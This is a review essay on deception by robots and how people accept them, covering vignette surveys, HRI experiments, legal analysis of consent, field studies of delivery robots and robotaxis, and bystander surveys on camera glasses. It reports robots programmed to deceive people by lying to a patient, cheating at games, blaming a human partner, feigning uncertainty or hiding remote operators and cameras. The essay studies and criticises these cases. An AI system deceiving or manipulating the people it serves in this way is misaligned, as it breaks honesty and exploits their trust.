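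Participants rated their approval from −100 to +100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100. They then explained how they would justify what the robot did and said whether anyone else had been deceptive.

| Story | Average approval | Average deceptiveness | Gave one of the common justifications | Thought only the robot deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the husband | +22.7 | 62.4 | 58% | 79% |
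| Show of pain | −39.3 | 60.4 | 27% | 75% |
| Secret recording | −74.6 | 78.3 | 24% | 20% |

People found the lie and the show of pain about equally deceptive, but on average they approved only of the lie. Most of those who justified it said it prevented harm (64 people) or spared Maria's feelings (34). Only 10 said it couldn't be justified. Approval varied widely, however, so many participants disliked the lie.

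Nearly all of those who defended the show of pain said the robot was trying to bond with its colleagues. Philosophers disagree about whether such displays are deceptive, but participants were no more likely to be unsure about this story than about the others. They may have disapproved partly because a human had to do the robot's work for no good reason.

The fewest people defended the recording. Of these, 23 mentioned robberies or safety, and 15 thought the owner might be checking how well the robot cleaned. Another 58 people said the recording could not be justified, even though the question asked how they would justify it.

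In the recording story, 80.1% of participants also named a deceiver other than the robot. Most often they named the property's owner or manager (111 people), while 16 people named the programmer or creator. Rosero and colleagues conclude that people saw this robot as a vessel for somebody else's deception, which is how people normally think about hidden cameras. But this story, unlike Maria's, included an obvious person to blame. If a care home manager had ordered the lie in Maria's story, more readers might have blamed someone other than the robot there too.

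Each type of deception appeared in only one story, so differences in the ratings could come from the type or the setting. People may have condemned the third robot just because someone was secretly filming guests in their accommodation. A version with the camera in a smoke alarm would show how much difference the robot makes. When Rosero and colleagues asked participants which behaviour they had been rating, only 60% of those who read the third story clearly named the recording.

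A more basic problem is that readers knew about the recording from the story, while a real guest would see only a robot cleaning and find nothing to disapprove of. The ratings therefore indicate how people feel when they find out, but provide little evidence of how they would behave around the robot beforehand. The readers were also not in Maria's position, and she might not want a robot to lie to her, however many strangers approve.

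### What happens when robots deceive people directly

In *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, Esposito, Rossi and Rossi reviewed 16 human-robot interaction (HRI) studies in which researchers deliberately programmed robots to deceive the participants. They excluded studies in which people only watched a robot deceive someone else in an imaginary scenario. The 16 studies had 2,663 participants in total, but one study accounts for 1,565 of these and several had fewer than 25. The outcomes varied too much to combine statistically, and Esposito and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate.

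Some of the deceptions helped people, or at least did them no obvious harm. In one study, people did more voluntary repetitions of an exercise when a robot expressed feelings or claimed to share their preferences than when it was socially neutral. Most judged the robot either not deceptive or acceptably deceptive. In another study, a robot reacted with happy surprise to older adults' performance on a combined movement and thinking task, even when they kept answering wrongly. Their performance did not improve, but they found the task less taxing. In a game of whack-a-mole, a robot announced the player who had lost most often as the winner of close rounds. Learning of this barely changed players' willingness to play again.

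Other deceptions damaged trust. After a robot blamed its human partner for the robot's own mistake, people entrusted it with fewer tokens in a game and rated it as less kind and responsible. In a driving simulator, a robot lied about police on the road, and 45% of drivers in the laboratory and 31% of those online followed its advice. Drivers trusted it less once they discovered the lie, whether or not it apologised.

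How a robot cheats also affects whether people recognize it as cheating. In one experiment, 73 students played rock-paper-scissors with a robot that cheated either by changing its hand after seeing theirs or by announcing the wrong winner. Both kinds of cheating made the game more engaging. Students typically saw the changed hand as deliberate cheating, but more often put the wrong announcement down to a programming mistake. People may therefore give a company the benefit of the doubt when its robot says something false, much as students did with the misleading language model when they couldn't tell instructed falsehoods from honest errors.

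Esposito and colleagues found few experiments on leaving out or concealing relevant information. The closest was a study of 20 people in which a robot moved slowly at first, then much faster. The participants felt outwitted, but the robot hid only its speed. So researchers have done the least experimental work on the type of deception that survey respondents disliked most.

### The colluding desk lamps

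People can also see deliberate deception in very simple machines. In *Scammed By Robots*, Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel had 48 people gamble for chocolate coins by trying to find the ace among three shuffled cards on a tablet. They played with two robots that looked like desk lamps. The dealer robot moved as though it were shuffling the cards, and the adviser robot recommended a card by pressing a button. Neither could speak, and a hidden experimenter controlled both.

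The adviser was right in the first nine rounds. The tenth was double or nothing. The adviser was right again for half the participants, but for the other half it picked the wrong card and they lost everything. The two robots then turned towards each other and bobbed up and down in sync to celebrate.

In interviews, 18 of the 24 participants who lost brought up the robots' intentions, although nobody had asked participants directly about a conspiracy. Of these 18, 16 said that the robots had worked together to deceive them. One said "it was their plan all along". Only two attributed the bad advice to a mistake. Nobody in the group that won mentioned the robots' intentions.

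The losers also had more negative attitudes towards robots in general on all three parts of a standard questionnaire. In the interviews, 15 of the 20 losers who discussed their general attitudes were negative, compared with 1 of the 22 winners who did. There were only borderline differences in how warm the adviser seemed and how close people thought the two robots were to each other.

These results show that gestures alone can suggest a plot, but they don't isolate the effect of deception. Unlike the winners, the losers received bad advice, lost their winnings and then watched two robots celebrate. A third group that lost without the celebration would help separate these causes. Heimann Saadon and colleagues also measured attitudes right after the game, when people were still upset, and acknowledge that the effect may not last.

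In the interview extracts, participants accuse the robots rather than the researchers who programmed them. Rosero's readers mostly blamed the owner rather than the cleaning robot. Perhaps people blame whoever seems to gain, which would be the flat's owner in Rosero's study and the dealer in the interviews. If so, a company might escape blame when its robots appear to act for themselves.

### White lies and trust between people

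Sætra argues that only humans can be responsible for what robots do, so when a robot deceives someone, its designer is the one deceiving. Unpredictable behavior in a complicated machine is no excuse, because someone chose to build it that way. Sætra also describes *partial deception*, in which a person knows the robot is a machine but can't help reacting to it as though it were alive.

Sætra is more concerned about the effect on society. People who trusted a robot and were deceived will trust less the next time, and Sætra expects them to become warier of other people too. Over a much longer period, evolution might begin to favour less trusting people, because those who respond less to social signals would be harder to exploit. Signals such as a sympathetic face could also become less informative if machines can produce them on demand.

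The gambling experiment offers some support for the first stage of this argument, since two robots seemed to lower people's opinion of robots in general. It didn't measure trust in humans, and Sætra says the spread to human relations still needs research. Distrust may not spread that far, because people who learn that robots sometimes deceive them could become warier of robots alone. That would often be sensible, though people would also be warier of honest robots. Deception that nobody discovers wouldn't make people more cautious at all. The evolutionary part of the argument is even more speculative, because it would take many generations and robots will surely change much faster than that.

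Few people would want to forbid all robot deception. Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, whose account Danaher builds on, defend lies that serve a greater good, including ordinary tact, such as telling a friend who asks about their poem that it must have taken a lot of work. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in a 2018 opinion piece in Technology and Society, suggests that deception could calm someone who panics during a rescue or help in caring for people with dementia. But he also asks whether good intentions are enough to justify giving a robot the ability to deceive.

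Even kind lies have a downside, according to Sætra. Someone who always says their partner's outfit looks good is no longer useful as a judge of outfits. Similarly, if a robot praises a patient's exercises however badly they go, the patient may keep exercising but can't learn from the praise whether they are doing it right.

Who benefits also matters. The lie to Maria may comfort her, but it could also save the care provider from paying somebody to sit with her. If comfort is the aim, the people responsible should be willing to explain the lie to her family, and to stop if it no longer helps her. A hidden camera in a rented flat would usually fail such a test, because it works only while the guests don't know about it.

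### The person behind the home robot

Companies now sell humanoid robots for housework, and people sometimes do part of that work by controlling the robots from elsewhere. When 1X opened orders for its NEO humanoid in October 2025, it told buyers they could schedule a company employee to guide the robot remotely through chores it couldn't yet do on its own.

A visitor who sees the robot folding towels will probably think that it can fold towels by itself and that nobody is watching. If an operator is at the controls, both beliefs are wrong. The robot appears to have a skill it lacks and conceals an observer, so it combines superficial-state and hidden-state deception, as one would expect from Sætra's objection. Most people also behave differently in front of a stranger than in front of an appliance. HRI Value Compass' *Privacy*, a summary of research on what people value in robots, reports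 discomfort at the idea that an operator could see highly private moments at home. It adds that people may need guaranteed time without the robot, even if they can switch it off.

### Whether consent can repair the problem

*Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) examines Canadian law and concludes that telling people what a robot does and letting them decide is often an inadequate remedy for deception. A valid contract requires a "meeting of the minds", in which both sides understand the essence of the agreement, and information alone doesn't guarantee this. A patient may agree to a "tissue removal", for example, without realising that the surgeon will take out an entire organ. Robot buyers also usually have to accept the company's terms unchanged or go without the product.

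The law tends to put more responsibility on people who deal with each other in person. If someone lies about their identity in a letter, a court may treat the resulting contract as void. When the parties meet face to face, courts generally presume that each can judge who the other is. Berzuk and colleagues point out that social robots undermine this presumption, because people who meet one learn little about its sensors, its software or the company behind it.

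Signed consent to data collection can mean little, as a case from the testing of robot vacuum cleaners shows. Rosero and colleagues cite a report in *MIT Technology Review* that Roombas running test software had captured images of children and of people on the toilet. Contractors labelled the images to train future software, and some ended up in social media groups. The manufacturer, iRobot, said the people in the images had agreed to their collection, but those people presumably did not expect strangers to see them in the bathroom.

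Berzuk and colleagues also doubt that people can act on what they know. Films move people who know the characters don't exist, and a robot in the same room may affect them more strongly. In one study they describe, a robot pressed people to continue a tedious task, and nearly half did, although they were free to leave at any time. Some complied because they thought a machine couldn't understand their objections.

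This doubt is weaker when the deception is about recording. People may grow fond of a robot even if they know it isn't really fond of them, but if they know its camera is on, they can leave the room or cover the camera, whatever they feel about the robot. Disclosure is therefore likely to work better against hidden-state deception, the type Danaher considers most serious, than against shows of affection. But it has to come at the moment of recording and in a form people notice, because a paragraph accepted on the day of purchase won't remind anyone to close the bathroom door two years later.

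Berzuk and colleagues would also place duties on the companies. They compare a robot maker to a bar, which has a legal duty to take steps to keep its customers safe because it profits from selling them alcohol, even though they chose to drink. Under a similar duty, a company that uses a friendly design to lower people's guard would have to protect them from the results. Danaher mentions a related model, the duties of loyalty that lawyers owe their clients, but notes that such duties currently cover only a narrow range of professional relationships.

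A duty of this kind could also protect people who never agreed to a robot's terms. The owner of a home robot can accept those terms for themselves, but not for a plumber or a neighbour's child. In the Airbnb story, the owner could have consented to every camera on the robot, and the guests would still not have known it was recording them.

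## Field observation of robots among passers-by

Experimenters make sure that people notice the robot, either by having it ask for something or by describing it in a story. On an ordinary street, most people are thinking about something else. They may step around a robot while talking to someone and forget it a minute later, and an experiment that counts who opened a door would not record this.

Field researchers follow robots at work to observe the people who pass them. Some use ethnography, spending long periods in a place, watching and talking to the people there. Others film encounters and replay a few seconds many times to see who moved first and how the other responded. This second method draws heavily on Garfinkel, who studied how people make their actions understandable to each other. Neither method shows how common an event is, because researchers pick the encounters that interest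 them.

### Ten seconds outside a restaurant

Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, followed delivery robots through Milton Keynes and Northampton in England. The robots belong to Starship Technologies, weigh about 35 kilograms and come up to an adult's knee. The researchers filmed with two cameras over three days and placed some orders themselves so they could record a delivery from start to finish.

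One clip shows a ten-second encounter between a robot and a worker delivering food to a restaurant. The worker has begun to put traffic cones by an open basement door, and a colleague seems to be handing up a second cone through a hatch when the robot approaches. The worker looks at it and pulls a trolley back out of its way. The robot stops, then turns to its right, and the worker shifts position while watching it. When the robot starts to roll forward, the worker pulls the trolley in further to clear more of the pavement. The robot turns briefly left, then more sharply right, and the worker pulls in the front of the trolley as well. The worker goes back to the cones only when the robot has room to pass, and still watches it. Meanwhile, other pedestrians curve round the robot.

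A worker moved a trolley three times and put off placing a cone beside an open basement so a robot could pass a restaurant. Someone who looked up only at the end would have seen the robot driving itself. Pelikan and colleagues call what the worker did accommodation work, and argue that people on the street had in effect "granted passage" to the robot. Elsewhere, a passer-by interrupted a walk to press the button at a crossing where a robot was waiting. Most accommodation was much slighter, such as a pedestrian turning sideways and lifting a bag to fit between a robot and a lamp-post.

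Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti (2025), in *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration*, used footage from the same fieldwork to compare this with how pedestrians treat each other. Pedestrians normally expect someone walking alone to go round people walking together, but in these clips the group gives way to the robot. Three people on a wide pavement bend into an arc around a robot heading straight for them. On a narrower pavement, two people fall into single file and squeeze past a post by walking along the kerb.

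In another clip, a robot steers round a bin with rubbish bags piled against it and ends up in the middle of the pavement. A person pushing a buggy the other way is already keeping close to the shop fronts to leave room, but the robot carries on towards the shops. The person has to stop, and blows out their cheeks as it passes. People in England generally let someone with a buggy go first where space is tight, and the gesture suggests that this person thought the robot should have done so. The clip complicates the comparison between making way for a robot and making way for a pram.

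### Stopping without giving way

The robots in these clips brake for people, sometimes so hard that their back wheels leave the ground. Braking prevents a collision, but people can't tell from it what the robot will do next. At the entrance to a shopping centre, a robot braked just after one pedestrian had crossed in front of it. A second pedestrian, who had paused to let the robot through, took this as a chance to go. The robot then set off again towards the second pedestrian's path.

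Barry Brown and two colleagues use the term *halting problem*, borrowed from computer science, for cases where a self-driving car stops and nobody can tell whether it is giving way or stuck. According to University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), the researchers analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos. In one, a family of four is standing at the kerb of a residential street. As the car slows, the two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car moves off and they jump back onto the pavement. The only person in the car, a passenger in the back seat, winds down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

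These videos are several years old, and enthusiasts filmed them to test the cars, so they are weak evidence of how often today's robotaxis do this. Brown still considers the underlying problem unsolved. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), he explains that drivers slow down or speed up to show each other what they intend, and that this exchange is hard for computers to interpret.

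*Walking with Robots*, which Brown co-wrote, describes the same problem with cleaning robots at a large European airport. In one clip, a robot stops in front of a couple and, close beside them, a mother and child. Everyone waits for a few seconds. When the people begin to walk round the robot, it sets off too, and the mother has to pull her child along to get past in time.

Another clip shows a robot heading for the gap between the first and second customers in a café queue. They move apart to let it through, but it stops and wiggles slightly side to side, so the second customer widens the gap. The robot then turns away and goes round the end of the queue, where the third customer has to move as well. Between people, making room is usually enough, because the other person then goes through.

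The researchers chose clips that show such trouble clearly, and they acknowledge that the robots mostly avoided collisions and held people up only briefly. They argue that small frustrations add up as robots become more common, though they take seriously the view that this performance is good enough because people in public places cope with small disruptions all day. The robots also make work for the airport's cleaners, who have to supervise them, drive them away when they get stuck and sometimes clean the same floor again.

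### Robot privilege in Seoul

For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, two researchers spent more than 120 hours over two weeks in a business district and a partly residential district in Seoul. They walked beside delivery robots, interviewed people at 15 participating businesses and talked to more than 30 others who regularly shared the pavement with the robots. "That thing only goes straight. People go around," said one person who handed out leaflets there, describing what the researchers call robot privilege.

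The robots honked or played their recorded request almost exclusively at people, and went round dogs, signs, boxes and other robots in silence. One robot honked repeatedly at a leaflet distributor absorbed in a phone. On another occasion, a robot quietly went round a barking dog.

A delivery robot that drives round a dog can evidently leave its path, which suggests that robots may be able to give way to people even when they don't. The robot may have had less room beside the leaflet distributor, though, and the study gives no counts or measurements to settle this. A human courier would also say "excuse me" to a person and nothing to a box, but would often just walk round someone staring at a phone.

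The robots also had human help that the public was not supposed to notice. Operators in casual clothes and face masks followed them with phones and controllers, adjusting their routes and speed and dealing with breakdowns. In the morning, the operators manually drove the robots to the places where they waited for orders. When a customer came to collect food, the operators hid in nearby buildings and came out only if the customer needed help. Yet the docking stations had large "autonomous driving" signs. The researchers call this *staged autonomy*, a show of self-sufficiency that depends on hidden workers.

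Staged autonomy is a form of hidden-state deception. It is fairly harmless to a customer, who gets lunch either way, but it matters more to someone a robot has just honked at. That person sees nobody to complain to, even though somebody who can slow the robot down may be a few metres behind it. People who worked on the street were harder to fool. One building manager had learned that a young man walking behind a robot meant it was a test day.

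Shop staff did some of the hidden work too. Motorcycle couriers come in and pick up an order, but with a robot the staff have to carry the food outside and load it themselves. An app keeps beeping if they are slow to open the lid. Some shops refused robot orders at busy times, but pedestrians can't opt out like this.

Many people still seemed fond of the robots. Passers-by called them cute. Street workers more often used the Korean word *giteukhada*, which expresses the admiration an adult might feel for a child who has managed an errand. A cargo driver who knew that two robots came past together at lunchtime moved a cart aside for them without apparent resentment. The researchers call the pattern "privilege", but the people they quote mostly describe it in milder terms.

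### People who can't step aside

All these ways of making room require someone to see the robot in time, guess where it is going and move quickly. Someone in a wheelchair can't walk along the kerb to get past a post. A blind pedestrian may not know a robot is there, particularly if it has just silently changed course. A pedestrian who hears a honk can tell that something is close but not which way to move. People with good eyesight also miss robots when they are looking at something else. In Seoul's business district, pedestrians looking at their phones often stopped short or nearly collided with knee-high robots.

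In the best-known case, in Pittsburgh in 2019, a Starship robot stood on the kerb ramp that Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, needed as she crossed a busy road near the university. Someone on foot would have stepped up the kerb next to the robot and probably thought no more about it, but Ackerman was still in the road when the lights changed. She managed to get onto the pavement, and the University of Pittsburgh suspended its robot trial after she described the incident publicly.

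Stopping is normally the safe thing for a robot to do, but small wheeled robots often depend on the same ramps as wheelchairs, and a ramp may have room for only one of them. In Seoul, some robots stalled on ramps. A shopkeeper there said that when a parked bicycle blocked a robot's way, the robot sometimes waited until somebody moved the bicycle. A wheelchair user would then have to get round both the bicycle and the robot.

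Field studies provide little evidence of how often this happens. Reeves and colleagues point out that neither of the researchers who did the filming has a physical disability or impaired sight or hearing, which limited what they could learn from walking the same route as a robot. People with disabilities would probably notice different problems, and sooner.

Complaints about pavement robots have also become political. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* recounts that San Francisco residents called for a ban soon after delivery robots appeared there, over concerns about safety and jobs. In Chicago, a petition started in late 2025 called on the city to pause its robot trial until it had published findings on safety and accessibility. Operators usually reply that their robots travel at about walking pace and stop when someone is in the way. This is a reasonable answer to people who fear being run over,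 but a stopped robot can still block a ramp that someone needs.

*Is Robot Labor Labor?* recommends that when cities permit robots, they study the effects on disadvantaged pavement users, and that operators publish how often humans have to intervene. That figure would be useful to passers-by as well as regulators, especially if it included interventions by people who don't work for the company.

### Helping robots out of the snow

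Some people not only step aside for robots but also help them. In *Inconsequential Encounters*, Dobrosovestnova (2025) describes watching Starship robots for four days in Tallinn in December 2021, when they often got stuck in heavy snow. She saw five people help them. Three cleared snow with a foot or gave a robot a push, one lifted an electric scooter out of the way, and one pressed the button at a crossing.

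She also collected 194 social media posts about the robots. Many posters found them adorable or admired how hard they seemed to work, and one was angry that somebody had filmed a struggling robot without helping it. Others objected to helping. One wrote, "Don't give free labor to the company that owns the robots," and would have left them to rust. Another wondered whether a request for help had come from the robot or from a low-paid worker operating it remotely.

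Dobrosovestnova argues that such help can be both work and care. It has some commercial value because it keeps deliveries moving, but people may also help out of sympathy for the robot or concern for whoever is waiting for the food. She is more critical of robots designed to look needy, since a company could use them to manipulate people into working for it. A robot that is really stuck in snow at least gives people an accurate idea of its situation.

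*Peek into the 'White-Box'* describes a robot that invited help without asking for it aloud. Researchers in Sydney built what looked like a delivery robot, controlled it remotely, and had it stop at a puddle full of leaves that they had placed on a university campus. A pair of lenses like binoculars then flipped open on top. People who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the puddle and a message that the robot was unsure and needed help. Most of those who helped told it to keep going, while a few cleared the path or pushed the robot.

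The table combines the study's counts of help with an estimate of how many people passed by, which is the average foot traffic multiplied by the time the robot was out.

| Location | People passing per minute | Hours | Estimated passers-by | Acts of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement at the edge of campus | 7.3 | 6.5 | 2,850 | 14 |
| Main path to public transport | 28.2 | 5.5 | 9,300 | 10 |
| Courtyard | 5 | 3.5 | 1,050 | 5 |

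This is about one act of help for every 450 passers-by. The rate among people who had the chance to help must be higher, because the robot wasn't stuck the whole time and 17 of the 29 acts involved groups. Still, hardly anyone helped. The researchers added a waving flagpole and later a beep, but neither much changed how many people got involved.

Of 21 people who noticed the robot and left, nine hadn't realised it needed help. Another nine had, but five of these held back because they saw it as someone else's property. One thought it would be rude to touch it. Politeness can therefore discourage people from helping a robot as well as encourage them to help.

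Among the helpers, ten said the experience made them trust the robot more, six said it made no difference, and one trusted it less. Some thought a robot that recognised its own uncertainty must be intelligent, and five believed it was using their answers to learn. Both beliefs were wrong, because the robot was a remote-controlled box. People who chose to stop and help were also probably better disposed towards robots than those who walked past. The study suggests that admitting a weakness can win trust, but a company could win trust just as well by designing robots to show feigned uncertainty. The researchers warn that relying on bystanders in this way could amount to free labour and that attempts to attract more help could become manipulative.

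Novelty doesn't explain who pays attention to robots. In Tallinn, where the delivery service had started only a few months earlier, few people ignored the robots completely. In the English towns, where the robots had been running for years, people rarely paid them any obvious attention. Habit would account for that difference, but not for Sydney, where most people on the campus walked straight past a robot although none had been deployed there before.

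### Teasing, blocking and taking advantage

People don't always defer to robots. In England, a pedestrian grabbed and pulled a robot's antenna, and a group of excited children blocked a robot while they inspected it. People in Seoul playfully stood in the robots' way and touched their sensors. A delivery rider there saw this as a practical problem for the business, because "everyone touches it at least once". Dobrosovestnova saw no bullying in Tallinn, apart from people who stood in front of a robot or nudged it to see what it would do.

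Video can also show what led up to apparent abuse of a robot. Pelikan and colleagues filmed a window cleaner who saw a robot coming, stopped work and moved out of its way. A person would normally hurry through after a favour like this, but the robot seemed to slow down. The cleaner said "Come on, then," and then "hurry up," and kicked it lightly. The film shows that the cleaner had already made way and was tired of waiting, but a list of incidents might record only an attack on a robot.

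Robotaxis are easier to take advantage of, because they stop for anyone who stands in front of them. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The next year, two men in the city stood in front of a Waymo car and asked the woman inside for her phone number. They were exploiting the car's caution, which left its passenger stuck. These cases show that people can take advantage of a car that always stops, as Millard-Ball argued, but they don't confirm his prediction that pedestrians in general would start stepping out in front of robotaxis.

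Companies can respond by making their cars wait less. In late 2025, a Waymo manager told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which he considered necessary to expand in San Francisco's busy streets. This could also benefit other road users, because a car that clearly goes first is easier to deal with than one that stops for 11 seconds and then starts moving when a family steps off the kerb.

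A self-driving car that becomes more assertive may be quicker to take its own turn, or it may take turns that belong to someone else. Both reduce delays for the passenger, and a person at the kerb who sees one car go by can't tell which has happened. To find out, researchers would need to compare how often the cars gave way in similar situations, and how often other people had to brake or step back, before and after the cars became more assertive.

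### Whether people are being courteous or exploited

Most of the accommodation in these studies took people a few seconds, and they do as much for human strangers every day. When someone holds back to let a stranger through a gap, the stranger usually speeds up a little, nods or turns sideways to take up less room. Most people may expect no more than this in return. Pelikan and colleagues similarly write that accommodation "does not imply acceptance" and suggests some reciprocity between the two sides, but the robots they filmed reciprocated very little.

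The people who freed robots from the snow have the least reason to feel exploited. They could see what was wrong and could have walked on, and some evidently enjoyed helping. They would have more reason to feel exploited if a company kept sending robots out in heavy snow because it knew passers-by would dig them out, making their help part of its business plan.

The person with the buggy had less choice. The robot would probably have braked if they had kept going, but few people would risk a buggy to find out. This gave the robot the advantage that a committed player has in a game of chicken, even if its route round the bin was just clumsy. One such encounter is a nuisance, but if Starship's engineers repeatedly saw this in their recordings and did nothing about it, it would be hard to keep calling it an accident.

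The airport's cleaners prefer to run the robots at night, when the gates are quieter, so much of the disruption seems avoidable. There may be good reasons to clean during the day. But the robots also help present the airport as modern, and if that is partly why they run among the queues, passengers are giving up time and space for the airport's image.

The honking robots in Seoul come closest to exploitation, because they can apparently drive around at least some of the things in their way. A pedestrian who hears one honk a week is barely affected, but someone who hands out leaflets on the same corner all day may have to move dozens of times, and a wheelchair user may be unable to move at all. An average delay per pedestrian would not show how much the robots affect these last two people.

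## Surveys and interviews on accepting camera glasses

Most of the evidence on camera glasses comes from asking people what they think, because their reactions are hard to observe. Researchers can film people making way for a delivery robot, which everyone can see, but people near someone wearing camera glasses may not notice the camera, or may notice it and just look away. What people say about the glasses depends on who they are and how much they have been told.

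Some researchers interview bystanders on the spot, shortly after someone wearing camera glasses sits down near them. Others describe imagined situations and ask people how they would feel or what they would do. Product researchers often prefer a standard scale so they can compare devices.

### What acceptance scales measure

The Wearable Acceptability Range (WEAR) scale measures how socially acceptable people find a device worn in public. To build it, Kelly wrote 97 statements based on interviews and earlier research, cut them to 50 with the help of three experts, and tested those by having people rate a Bluetooth headset, an Apple Watch or Google Glass (*My Device, My Self*, 2018). The final version has 14 statements, which people rate on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

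Eight of the statements are about what Kelly calls aspirational desires, such as "This device is consistent with my self-image". The other six are mostly about social fears, including whether the device raises privacy issues, could let its wearer take advantage of people, or might seem rude. Someone who loves a pair of glasses but has serious worries about them might give them 6 on all eight aspirational statements and only 2 on the other six (after reversing the negative ones, so that a high score is always favourable). The average is (8 × 6 + 6 × 2) / 14 = 4.3, which is above the scale's midpoint of 3.5, so a designer who looked only at the average would conclude that the glasses were acceptable.

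Most of the statements are written from the viewpoint of someone who might buy the device or admire its wearer. None of them covers whether people could tell that it was recording them. The scale may even favour hidden cameras, because someone who doesn't realise that a pair of glasses contains a camera has no reason to say that it raises privacy issues.

Acceptance also depends on what people are told about a device. In *The Wearer, the Device, and Its Use*, Kelly and Gilbert (2018) used the scale with 1,387 people in Silicon Valley and the American Midwest. People found a head-worn device more acceptable when it was described as a medical device than as a "brain fitness tool". The difference was 0.78 standard deviations, which is large for a change of label, and the researchers had expected the opposite. A stranger on a train sees no label and has to guess what the device is for. Silicon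 Valley participants were also more accepting of wearables than Midwesterners.

Many other studies also ask users or likely buyers. For *Speculative Privacy Concerns About AR Glasses Data Collection*, Gallardo, Choy and colleagues interviewed 21 people who already used augmented reality (AR), which adds digital images or information to what the user sees. The interviewees worried about bystanders, but they were imagining themselves as the wearer. In an Australian survey advertised on Facebook, 58.6% of respondents owned smart glasses, which the researchers warn in an article on Nspirement is almost certainly far above the rate among the general public. Studies that do ask onlookers may not ask about being filmed. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a review, describes one in which people looked at photographs of nurses and doctors in different smart glasses and rated how warm,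 competent and trustworthy they seemed. The ratings show how the glasses affect people's impressions of the wearer, but not whether a patient would mind being filmed.

### Google Glass and the café interviews

Wearable cameras caused trouble before they were a consumer product. Steve Mann, an engineer who had worn computerised eyewear for years, reported in 2012 that an employee at a Paris McDonald's had assaulted him because of it. Google Glass, which had a camera and a small display above one eye, reached its first users the following year, and people soon nicknamed its wearers "Glassholes". Kelly attributes the backlash largely to the possibility of secret filming, and notes that people found the device creepy and uncool. Better-looking frames address only the second complaint.

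Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno (2014) interviewed 31 people in eight Seattle cafés in 2013 for *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses*, a study of how bystanders respond to such glasses. In each of the 12 sessions, one researcher sat down and worked while wearing video glasses with a dummy camera attached. A second researcher, already seated, then approached other customers, mostly choosing those who had reacted to the glasses or had probably seen them.

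Even so, 11 of the 31 had not particularly noticed the glasses, although the mock-up was clumsy and had a visible camera. The researchers had also left out people who were absorbed in their laptops or in conversation.

After hearing what the glasses could do, 16 people were indifferent, 12 reacted negatively and one was positive. Some had mixed feelings. Ten thought being recorded by the glasses was much the same as being recorded by a phone, and several pointed out that security cameras already filmed them everywhere. Eight thought being recorded by the glasses was different from being recorded by a phone. Sixteen people said the glasses were subtler than other cameras. One dance student asked about the glasses, "Does it blink?" and said that a phone makes it obvious when someone is recording.

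Whether people minded also depended on what the recording might reveal and to whom. A foster parent worried that someone might identify the children in her care, and a social worker feared that violent ex-partners could use footage to find their victims. A retired marine biologist said he would look the wearer over and would not mind if the wearer seemed like an ordinary man rather than a pervert. He was relying on normal appearances, which are a poor guide to what someone will later do with a video.

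The interviewer took notes instead of recording, so the quotations are approximate, and 31 café customers in a technology city are not a representative sample. But unlike most later researchers, Denning and colleagues first found out whether people had noticed the device.

### Why a small light isn't enough

Manufacturers usually address secret filming with a recording indicator, generally a small LED on the frame. *Beyond LED Status Lights* (Koelle, Wolf and Boll, 2018) examines what privacy notices on body-worn cameras need to achieve. *To See and Be Seen* (Regenbrecht, Knott and colleagues, 2024) reports that Koelle's group found a blinking LED was not noticeable, understandable, secure or trustworthy.

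*Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), an analysis of YouTube videos made by people using Meta's glasses, reports that the recording light was hard to see during the day. Many bystanders didn't know what it meant, partly because they associated recording with a blinking red light. One user found that the glasses kept recording when the light was covered. Bystanders who see no light therefore have little reason to feel reassured, since it may be off, covered or hard to see in daylight.

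People who can see a cover over the lens know the camera can't film them, whatever the software is doing. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) cites a study in which participants strongly preferred physical shutters to LEDs for this reason. Steil, Koelle and colleagues (2018) built a shutter into a head-worn eye tracker and had it close when the system detected a private situation. While the shutter is closed, though, the wearer loses the features that need the camera.

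Bystanders also can't tell whether they are in the picture. An LED shows at most that the camera is on, so a person at the next table doesn't know whether to object. Koelle, Wallbaum and colleagues (2019) tried to address this with a screen that showed the camera's image to the people around it, and tested it in the field.

Civil inattention makes the problem worse because the light sits next to the wearer's eyes, where polite strangers avoid looking for long. Arminen and Heino found that many people on the street give a stranger only a very brief glance or none. To check reliably for a small white light, people would have to stare at every stranger in glasses, which breaks the same norm that a wearer breaks by recording them.

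### Wearers and bystanders in China

*Mind the Gap* is the most detailed comparison of wearers and bystanders. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 525 people in mainland China, 232 as wearers and 293 as bystanders. The wearers came from smart-glasses groups and forums, but only 23% had ever owned or used a pair, so most were potential buyers. The bystanders came from university mailing lists.

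Wearers and bystanders each considered the same six scenes from their own role and answered on seven-point scales. The scenes were a street with travel companions, a shopping mall, an office meeting, a hospital, a private party and a gym. On average, wearers considered recording reasonable in all six, with ratings from 5.92 in the street to 4.17 in the gym (4 is neutral). Bystanders were more worried about privacy than wearers, at 5.07 against 4.59, but the difference is fairly modest, and many wearers were more worried than many bystanders.

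Wearers and bystanders differed most in how concerned they were about the party and the mall, and did not differ significantly about the hospital or the meeting. Wang and colleagues conclude that wearers systematically underestimate the effect on other people's privacy. That doesn't explain the hospital result, where wearers were about as concerned as bystanders but still less willing to do what bystanders wanted.

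Wang and colleagues asked bystanders what information and protection they would want, and asked wearers what they would provide. The two groups disagreed mainly about control, and mostly in places where people feel exposed. The survey covered ten items, including the purpose of the recording, how long the wearer would keep it, and face blurring. Only two items showed a significant gap across all six scenes. Bystanders wanted more say over the sharing of recordings than wearers would give them, and they were more likely to want wearers to ask for consent first. The gaps were widest in the gym, reaching 1.04 points for sharing, 0.98 for telling people what was being recorded, and 0.81 for prior consent. The difference between the groups was not significant when averaged across all scenes and items.

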